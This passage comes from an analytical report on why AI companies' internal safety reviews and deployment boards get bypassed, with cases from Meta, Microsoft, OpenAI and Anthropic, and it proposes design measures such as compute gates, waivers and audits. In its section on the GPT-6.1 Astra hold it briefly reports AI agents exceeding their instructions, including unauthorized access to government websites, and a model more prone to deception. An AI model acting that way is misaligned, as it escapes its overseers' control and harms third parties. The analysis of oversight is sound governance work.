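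Microsoft, like Meta, uses an automated questionnaire to direct projects to the right requirements, but the two companies handle serious cases differently. Microsoft's rules require a team to notify the central office if its product meets certain criteria. At Meta, a team with a deadline often decides for itself whether to do so.

Audits may not make up for this. Suppose one automated decision in every 1,000 misses a serious danger. An audit of 500 random decisions would have about a 61 percent chance of finding no such mistake. Random audits are good at finding common errors, but an auditor who wants to find rare, serious ones has to concentrate on the riskiest products.

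Meta later cut staff in its risk organization as well. If people review only a tenth of the cases, a company that keeps all its reviewers can give each remaining case ten times as much attention, while one that cuts half of them can give each case five times as much. The effect on safety depends on how the remaining reviewers use their time and whether the serious cases reach them. Meta does not appear to have published the results of its audits or how many cases people still review, so outsiders can't trace any change in a product to the new system.

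Legal obligations preserved part of Meta's old review process. Since 2012 Meta has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Current and former employees said the agreement made privacy reviews of products mandatory. For users in the European Union, decisions and oversight stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The agreement apparently left Meta free to automate much of the review, which suggests that a legal duty to review products does more to preserve the reviews than to keep human reviewers involved.

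### When influence without a veto is real

Responsible AI teams do change products they can't block. The clearest example is the compromise over sensitive requests in Ahlawat's study, in which the product team gave up part of what it wanted. Microsoft's cases are weaker evidence, because the company chose them and its office may have more power than an ordinary adviser.

Reviewers are most likely to change a product if they get involved while the design is still easy to change. It also helps if a rule requires product teams to consult them, so they don't have to find a sympathetic manager. But the Bard reviewers had a place in the process and still lost. To get a difficult change made, reviewers usually need support from somebody the product team can't ignore, such as a lawyer, a senior executive or a large customer.

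With that support, the team relies on someone else's veto, which it can lose when that person's priorities change. A lawyer will also back a reviewer more readily on discrimination in hiring, where the company could be sued, than on a harm that no law covers. The interview studies give almost no reason to expect advice alone to work against severe harms that fall on people outside the company and carry little legal risk.

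### Records that would settle the question

Companies already keep some of the records needed to test this conclusion. For each reviewer's request, a company would need to record when the reviewer first saw the product, what change she asked for, how much that change would delay or weaken the launch, what the product team did, and who made the final decision. The company could publish totals without naming products.

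An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing what product teams had to give up for each change. The invented figures below show how a company could report that its product teams accepted 70 percent of reviewers' requests.

| Requested change | Requests | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a week's work | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| A delayed launch or a lost feature | 50 | 5 | 10% |
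| All requests | 200 | 140 | 70% |

Reviewers at this company have real influence over small matters but very little over large ones. The overall figure does not show this difference. If the second row showed 50 percent, it would be good evidence that a team can change a product without a veto.

Even that figure could be misleading if reviewers request only the changes they expect to get. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff narrowed their requests because of how they expected product teams to respond. The record should therefore include serious risks that reviewers identified but never asked anyone to fix. It should also include a copy of the design from before the first review, so that reviewers don't get credit for changes the product team had already planned.

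A company could test the value of early access by taking products of similar, moderate risk, randomly assigning half to a review during design and half to a review just before launch, and comparing the changes that followed. Every product would still be reviewed before release. The value of a veto is hard to measure from Meta's switch to automated review because the company ended its fact-checking program and loosened its hate speech rules at about the same time. A rise in harm after 2025 could have come from any of these changes.

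## Does a safety board's veto hold when leaders want to release?

Responsible AI teams mostly have to persuade product teams to change their plans. A safety board with a veto has more formal power. Microsoft and OpenAI set up such a board in 2021, and a book, a magazine investigation and a trial have since made parts of its history public. Microsoft reportedly ran one test on the public without the board's approval. Former colleagues also accuse OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of twice giving false information about the board's reviews.

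### How the joint board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a statement to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Their teams then gave the board detailed documents on the risks they had found and how they had measured and addressed them. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and that Microsoft also ran its own safety review of each finished product.

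As in the Navy's SUBSAFE program, the people who wanted approval from the joint Microsoft-OpenAI board had to produce the evidence. But the board depended on them for its information, and somebody had to decide whether a new version of a model crossed a threshold. Microsoft's description doesn't cover who sat on the board, how members voted or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Penalties are also harder to impose for a joint board than for one inside a single company. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, so it could hardly punish Microsoft for skipping a review.

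### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India without the safety board's approval, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from the book.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 that the director Tasha McCauley found out from an employee, who took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said, "It just was kind of completely ignored," as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*.

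The accounts differ on how far OpenAI was responsible. Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey's reporting in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test, which would mean OpenAI's chief executive let a partner skip the review. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Farrow and Marantz found that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. In that version, Altman's failure was keeping the test from his directors.

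Microsoft has changed its account of the India test. In June 2024 it told The New York Times that the test had not used any OpenAI model. It later said that Bing had given some users results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board approved the test only afterward. Microsoft's 2023 statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 may still be accurate, since the public release came months after the test.

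This is a clear case of routing around oversight, and nobody seems to have been penalized for it. In the first section's inequality, q was low because the directors heard of the test only by chance, and F was close to zero because OpenAI needed Microsoft. Approval after the fact also protects people less than approval beforehand, because they have already used the model. Mowshowitz argues that results from the test later entered other models' training data, with plausibly permanent effects. That is speculative, but neither company could have undone the test by approving it afterward.

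### Three features and one approval

According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The complaint is that Altman misled the directors. Neither summary of Hagey's reporting includes a claim that the other two enhancements were released without approval.

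The directors were supposed to oversee the whole company, including its safety reviews, but they learned about those reviews mostly from the chief executive. Checking his statement would have taken little work. Two of the three features lacked approval, so a director who asked for the paperwork on one at random would have had a two in three chance of discovering a missing approval, and a director who asked about any two would have been certain to find one.

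### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best sworn evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman told her that the company's legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The court heard recorded testimony from her in May 2026, in which she complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

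Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had made the same accusation in a memo to the independent directors in 2023. But the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that his evidence came from Murati, including all the screenshots in that part of the memo. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". His memo therefore doesn't independently corroborate her testimony. Hagey provides some separate support, reporting that the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

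Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all. An expert witness said a board would find such conduct unacceptable, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman did this. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk lost, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported. He had sued over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so his loss doesn't show who was right about the safety board.

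Even Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, thinks it was "not crazy" to skip the review for this model. A new version of a model that reviewers have already examined may not need a full second review. Who makes that judgment matters more. If Altman did invent the lawyer's opinion, he exempted the model himself while appearing to have a legal ruling behind him. Requiring exemptions to be in writing and signed by the person who grants them would have made this much harder.

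### When directors used their strongest power

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive as well as refuse a release, and in November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. The safety board episodes were only part of the reason. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the company's $175 million startup fund, although he said he didn't benefit from it. They had also heard complaints about how he managed people. Mowshowitz argues that they fired Altman for dishonesty and that Altman's allies later presented the firing as a fight over AI safety.

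The OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman lasted less than a week. The directors wouldn't give their reasons. At one meeting, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors reinstated Altman. By the spring of 2025, all but one of the directors who had voted to remove him had left OpenAI.

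Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case. The directors had an undisputed right to fire Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff, and the staff sided with him. A different board might have won. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had also kept his memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". That secrecy may have protected their plan, but it also left employees with no explanation to weigh against Altman's popularity.

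Refusing to release one model is a much smaller step than firing Altman. Employees would face a few months of delay, whereas they believed his removal could destroy the company, so a release veto might hold even though the dismissal did not. But a director considering a veto against a determined chief executive also has to consider what she would do if he ignored it. At OpenAI, the obvious response is to fire him, which her predecessors tried without lasting success.

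Leaders can also weaken safety work without overruling anyone. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Four people who worked on or near the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1 to 2 percent. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

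### Who decides at three frontier developers

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its first members but has since left. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that formally controls OpenAI but not on the board of the for-profit company, according to Fortune (2025). He may attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Kolter said the agreement largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The committee's other three members sit on OpenAI's board, so most of the people who could stop a release also share responsibility for the business.

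The safety board comes in late in the release process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* arrange this differently. The table describes the 2025 versions. The companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed by late 2026.

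| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff who write a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule | Board of directors | Board gets notice before the company proceeds, with no set procedure for a veto | No public rule |
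| Record of disagreement | Company documents the advisory group's reasoning | Staff feedback goes to the board with the decision | No public rule |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development for models in the highest risk class | Extra safeguards for models able to automate AI research, released or not | Review before large-scale internal use of models able to speed up AI research |

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. If the chief executive goes ahead with a release against the group's advice, only the board can reverse him, and it can do so only if it learns of the disagreement in time. In the dispute over GPT-4's features, the directors got their information from the chief executive, whom they were supposed to oversee. A written copy of the advisory group's reasoning would help only if the committee received it directly from the group before the launch.

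Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger, because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides together with the chief executive and can presumably withhold agreement. But the officer is close to the work under review. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist understands the models better than an outsider would, which addresses the information problem in Aghion and Tirole's model. Kaplan also helps lead the company whose releases he may have to delay, somewhat like the NASA division chief who assessed his own activities.

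Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to judge from outside. The February 2025 version of its framework named three councils that might approve a plan for a dangerous model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The later version refers only to an appropriate governance function. The company may have good internal rules for choosing between the councils, but if it does not, a team could look for the one most likely to approve its plan.

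All three policies only partly cover internal use. A veto over release does not affect a model that employees are already running internally, and that model can still cause harm outside the company if it has internet access.

### The release and training run that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The model had also done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Jain said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions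 (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont described a delay, while the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) followed The Wall Street Journal in saying the release was scrapped. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) said only that the company had chosen not to release the model.

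The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. Pausing training is a stronger measure than blocking a release because it also limits what the company can use internally. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the company to decide when that condition is met.

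Researchers' concerns clearly mattered to the release decision, and the head of safety systems explained it publicly. But neither Beaumont nor Jackson names the person or committee that made either decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended them, Altman may have ordered them himself, or the Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on them. This matters for judging the veto because if Altman agreed with the researchers at once, the case shows that OpenAI's tests can change its leaders' minds, but reveals little about what would happen if he disagreed.

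Altman may have been easy to persuade. He had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, so releasing a model with known faults that week would have been awkward. But giving up a planned flagship release is expensive, and OpenAI could have shipped the model with a warning or limited it to certain customers, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon the same month. The decision is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, but weak evidence that a veto would hold against a chief executive determined to release.

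Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but finds it worrying that the company made it alone. His objection is close to Toner and McCauley's argument that AI companies can't govern themselves. A company that can stop a release whenever it sees fit can also decide to go ahead.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Five days after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated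 to NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants AI developers to work with the rigor of a nuclear power plant.

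He thinks the method must fail from time to time. If each launch had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of causing a serious failure, a company would have about a 46 percent chance of at least one such failure in 12 launches. The argument for trial and error is that learning from each failure would lower the chance for later launches. But if later models can do more damage, the expected harm per launch can rise even as failures become rarer. For example, if the chance of failure halves but the damage from each failure triples, the expected harm rises by half.

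OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also point to the model it had just held back. Robinson might answer that OpenAI was still waiting for failures before acting. On that reading, the company reacted well, but it paused training only after its agents had misbehaved.

Robinson had an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, and he gave up his job to say this. But he is one person, and people who resign in protest, as Leike also did, may not be typical. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, but nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's departure.

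A safety board can refuse a model because of a danger its tests reveal, but it has no grounds for refusing one whose dangers nobody has found. If the schedule leaves two weeks for testing, the board may vote freely and still approve a model it would have rejected after two months. An executive who sets the launch date can therefore influence the result without overruling the board. Nuclear regulators deal with this by requiring evidence of safety before a plant starts up, so late evidence delays the startup.

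### Why an unused veto is hard to interpret

Kolter has said that his committee can ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards are in place. Fortune reported in November 2025 that he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, citing confidentiality. If it had never done either, supporters could say that teams fixed their models before the review because they expected a refusal otherwise, while critics could say that the committee approves everything.

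A small model with invented numbers shows how both could be right about the same count. A team has a model that isn't ready. Releasing it now, instead of fixing it first, is worth B to the team. A refusal would cost the team R, and the board refuses unready models with probability v. The team submits the model unfixed when

(1 − v)B > vR

which is the same as v < B/(B + R). If B is 100 and R is 300, the team takes its chances whenever v is below 25 percent. The table assumes 20 unready models a year.

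| Chance that the board refuses an unready model | What teams do | Expected refusals | Unready models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Submit as it is | 0 | 20 |
| 5% | Submit as it is | 1 | 19 |
| 20% | Submit as it is | 4 | 16 |
| 30% | Fix it first | 0 | 0 |

The board that refuses four models a year lets 16 unready ones through, even though its count makes it look the strictest. The weakest and strongest boards both refuse none. The strongest board only has to be likely enough to refuse an unready model that submitting one is too risky, which doesn't require catching most of them. If leaders want a release badly, B rises and so does the required v. With B at 900, the board would have to refuse at least 75 percent of unready models to have the same effect.

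Teams make honest mistakes, so even a feared board should refuse a model occasionally. Suppose one submission in 20 has a serious fault its team has missed, and the board catches half of these. The chance of no refusals would be about 74 percent over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, and below 1 percent over 200. A frontier developer with a few major releases a year can therefore go a long time without a refusal even if its board works properly, but a company that reviews hundreds of products should see some refusals.

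The company's internal records could show whether the board deters teams from submitting unsafe models or is too weak to stop them. If teams fear the board, tests from months before a submission should show serious faults that are gone by the time the model reaches the board. Internal messages should also show that teams postponed some launches because they expected an objection. If the board is weak, the faults will still be there when it votes, launch dates will hold whatever the tests find, and some later accidents will match warnings that staff had already written down.

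GPT-6.1 Astra could be a case of deterrence if researchers stopped it because they knew the committee would refuse it. Messages from before September 28 would show whether anyone mentioned the committee.

None of these files would help find a model that never reached the board. To find one, someone would have to compare the board's agenda with server logs showing which models real users had used. In 2022 that comparison would have revealed the test in India, which a director instead learned about from an employee who stopped her as she left a meeting.

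## How frontier developers could build review that is not bypassed

Most of the evidence on why programs avoid reviewers comes from ministries, banks and large technology companies. Only some of it applies to frontier developers, which make a few very large decisions quickly and use models internally before releasing them.

### What carries over

The lessons about funding and the burden of proof should apply well to frontier developers, because neither depends on the size of the organization. NASA's safety staff were weak partly because programs paid for them. SUBSAFE's reviewers were strong because the program manager had to show that a submarine was safe.

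A company's size affects how its reviewers and programs get along. Anthropic had about 1,300 employees in 2025, after doubling its staff (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). In a company that small, a reviewer can get to know many of the people who train the models, so her advice can reach them early. But refusing approval is harder, because she may have to overrule friends. If her pay includes shares, a delayed launch may also cost her money.

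Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, or three to four releases a year. With so few releases, counting refusals doesn't reveal much, so someone has to examine the evidence behind each decision.

The biggest difference between the Navy and frontier developers is internal use. The Navy certifies a submarine before sending it to sea, but a developer's employees may use a model for months before its release. A review at release comes too late if the model is already helping to build its successor.

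### Sorting forty changes a month

Suppose an invented developer makes 40 changes a month to its models and products. It could sort them as follows.

| Tier | Changes a month | Example | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 30 | Fixing a display error | Software, from the team's answers to factual questions | Same day |
| Substantial | 8 | Letting a model send email | One reviewer | 10 working days |
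| Major | 2 | Training, internally using or releasing a new frontier model | A panel of reviewers | 20 working days |

If the developer releases a major model every 110 days and reviews each one before training, internal use and release, those reviews account for about ten major decisions a year. The other 14 might concern large updates or agents that gain access to outside systems.

Tiers reduce W, the wait in the first section's inequality, but they are likely to fail when teams describe substantial changes as routine. The questions should therefore cover facts that others can check, such as whether the model's weights changed or whether it gained a new tool. Auditors could also recheck three of the 30 routine changes each month, chosen at random. If a team misfiles one change a month, this check has a 10 percent chance of finding it that month and a 72 percent chance of finding at least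 one within a year.

Meeting the time limits requires enough reviewers. If a substantial change takes one reviewer five days, eight changes a month would take up all the working time of two reviewers, and the backlog would keep growing. With three reviewers, the earlier queueing model, extended to several reviewers, gives an average of about seven working days from submission to decision. If each major decision takes 60 reviewer-days, nine more reviewers could handle two a month and still have a third of their time for unexpected work. The office would need a total of 12 reviewers.

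A time limit also needs a rule for late answers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed American framework under which government testers would evaluate models before release, but developers could ship if the testers didn't finish in time. Such a requirement constrains developers only if the testers have enough staff to meet the deadline. If the answer on a substantial change is late, the invented developer could allow a small release that it can withdraw. On a major decision, a late answer should mean no, as under SUBSAFE's rules, even though this creates pressure for waivers when the office falls behind.

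### Why major decisions need locked gates

For substantial changes, a quick answer may be enough to get programs to submit. In the first section's example, a program gained 250 by submitting, from the help it received and the penalty it avoided. If the wait were seven working days, or 0.35 months, the program would lose 70 to delay and 100 to the expected changes. The total of 170 is less than the 250 it would gain, so it would submit.

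For a new frontier model, suppose a month's delay costs the team 2,000 and the expected cost of changes or a refusal is 1,500. A one-month review then costs 3,500. If the office's help is still worth 50 and the penalty for a bypass is still 1,000, the team gains at most 1,050 by submitting, even if a bypass is certain to be caught. Penalties alone are unlikely to stop teams from bypassing review of the largest decisions, because the stakes of a launch can grow almost without limit, while a company can do little worse to a manager than dismiss her.

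The developer should instead make a bypass physically difficult. The staff who run its computers would release chips only after the reviewers approved their use, with separate approvals for a large training run, for giving most employees access to the model, and for opening it to customers. Compliance would then depend much less on q, the chance of getting caught, because a team without approval would have nothing to run its model on.

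Reviewers can't learn everything before training begins. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. The training approval could therefore cover only a set amount of compute, after which the team would have to test the model before continuing.

The review is most likely to fail because of a dispute over what counts as a new run. A team could split one large run into several small ones or call it a continuation of an approved experiment. Counting all the computing that went into a model, including earlier runs, would close the simplest version of this loophole. A chief executive might also order staff to let a run start without approval, so the design needs safeguards against that.

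### Advisers, waivers and appeals

The developer would place advisers inside its model teams and leave decisions to separate reviewers. The advisers raise s, the value of the office's help, by finding problems while the design is still easy to change. But they may come to share the team's hopes for a launch, or keep quiet about a serious fault to keep the team's trust. Reviewers therefore need their own tests and their own budget, which the board of directors should set.

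Each waiver would list the system, the requirement it lifts, who granted it and why, any substitute safeguard, and an expiry date. A waiver normally removes F, the penalty for a bypass, but naming the person who granted it shifts part of that penalty to them.

Signatures can become routine, and a powerful executive may prefer to give permission orally. The computer staff should refuse to open a gate without the reviewers' approval or a numbered waiver. The board would receive a copy of every waiver for a major decision before the waiver took effect. If executives waived the same requirement several times in a year, the board would have to decide openly whether to keep it.

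Reviewers could appeal any waiver or overruling to the board, and the gate would stay closed for up to a week while the directors heard both sides. This raises k, the expected cost of the changes reviewers may demand, because a team can no longer count on a friendly executive to set aside the reviewers' objections. The appeal process may fail because reviewers fear that using it would hurt their careers, or because part-time directors can't judge a technical dispute in a week.

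Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases, commission outside tests and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. They warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they rely on the board's work, and that the board usually can't force directors to act.

Axon, which makes Tasers, went around its ethics board in 2022 when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned, which punished the company publicly but left it with almost no ethics board. A right to hear about projects before they were announced would have been more useful, provided someone checked whether the company respected it.

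### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company follows its own rules. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. Schuett argues that frontier developers need one because part-time directors depend on executives for information. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of internal audit can advise it on how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a safety policy had become a formality.

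At the invented developer, internal auditors would compare the list of approvals with logs showing which models were running and who was using them. Software could do most of this comparison daily. Internal audit raises q because it would reveal a missing approval even if nobody complained.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of decision-making cost the least and stay current longest, but a company can have excellent procedures and poor safety. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but failed to fix known software flaws. Checking a model directly would catch more of the technical danger but would require scarce experts and repeated tests.

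Auditing is also slow. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, and a frontier developer might release three models in that time. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, about half the usual gap between releases. Internal audit therefore works better as a check on the reviewers than as another approval step before release. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, which limits how many outsiders see sensitive material.

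Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. He also expects a shortage of people who know both auditing and AI. When he wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function, and he expected the first developer with one to get most of the publicity benefit. That publicity could persuade a company to create one, but it would also appeal to leaders who care only about appearances.

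### What the European code requires

Every safeguard in this design depends on executives and directors who could abolish it. Laws and outside agreements could make that harder.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must adopt a written safety framework that describes who is responsible for assessing and reducing severe risks, though it need not publish a particular organization chart, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The company must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points it chooses by measures such as training compute or user access, and complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

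Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for risk into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. Oversight belongs with a board committee or another independent body. The executive who monitors risk shouldn't also run the research or product work that creates it. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company may choose who provides assurance, but the findings must go to the board or an equivalent body.

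The code also requires companies to provide suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information for these jobs. Companies must promote a healthy risk culture, which includes not retaliating against employees who raise concerns with the authorities. These terms support most of the hypothetical design, but they don't give a reviewer a veto or require the board to hear an appeal. The code's drafters thought existing whistleblower protections fell short and asked the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

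### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

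SB 53 lets each company write its own rules. This fits a pattern described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the strictest state bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a developer can make its own review gates legally binding by writing them into that framework. Skipping a gate would then violate state law, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the value of a launch. A company can also weaken its framework, though it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

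SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

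These rules would protect a reviewer who reported a skipped gate if the framework included that gate. SB 53 might not protect a reviewer who objected to an ordinary product harm, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The draft federal Great American AI Act would extend leading state whistleblower rules nationwide and require third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

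### The attorneys general and OpenAI

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions on its governance. The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

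OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays under the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who weren't on the for-profit board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

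These terms make it harder for executives to abolish the committee quietly, but they don't protect the employees who supply its information. They also specify a power to halt a release but not one to stop internal use. The attorneys general could enforce the agreements only if they learned of a breach, most likely from an employee or from records they demand.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. If executives ignored a reviewer's objections, the reviewer could therefore hope for support from directors whom shareholders hadn't chosen. But the trust has no published role in approving individual models, and replacing a director would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

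According to Fortune, the seven co-founders hold a single share through a company, and that share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

The trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. Requesting a review would disrupt the company far less than removing a director, and it would show staff that the trustees check what executives tell the public.

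### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic did invite outsiders to examine that report. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

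The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly described the acceleration as "less than two". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was compatible with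 that figure, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the company was to the threshold and how unsure it was of which side it was on. The same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

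METR reviewed Anthropic's work under different terms during 2026, and the terms affected what readers could learn.

| Review | What METR used | What Anthropic could remove | Result |
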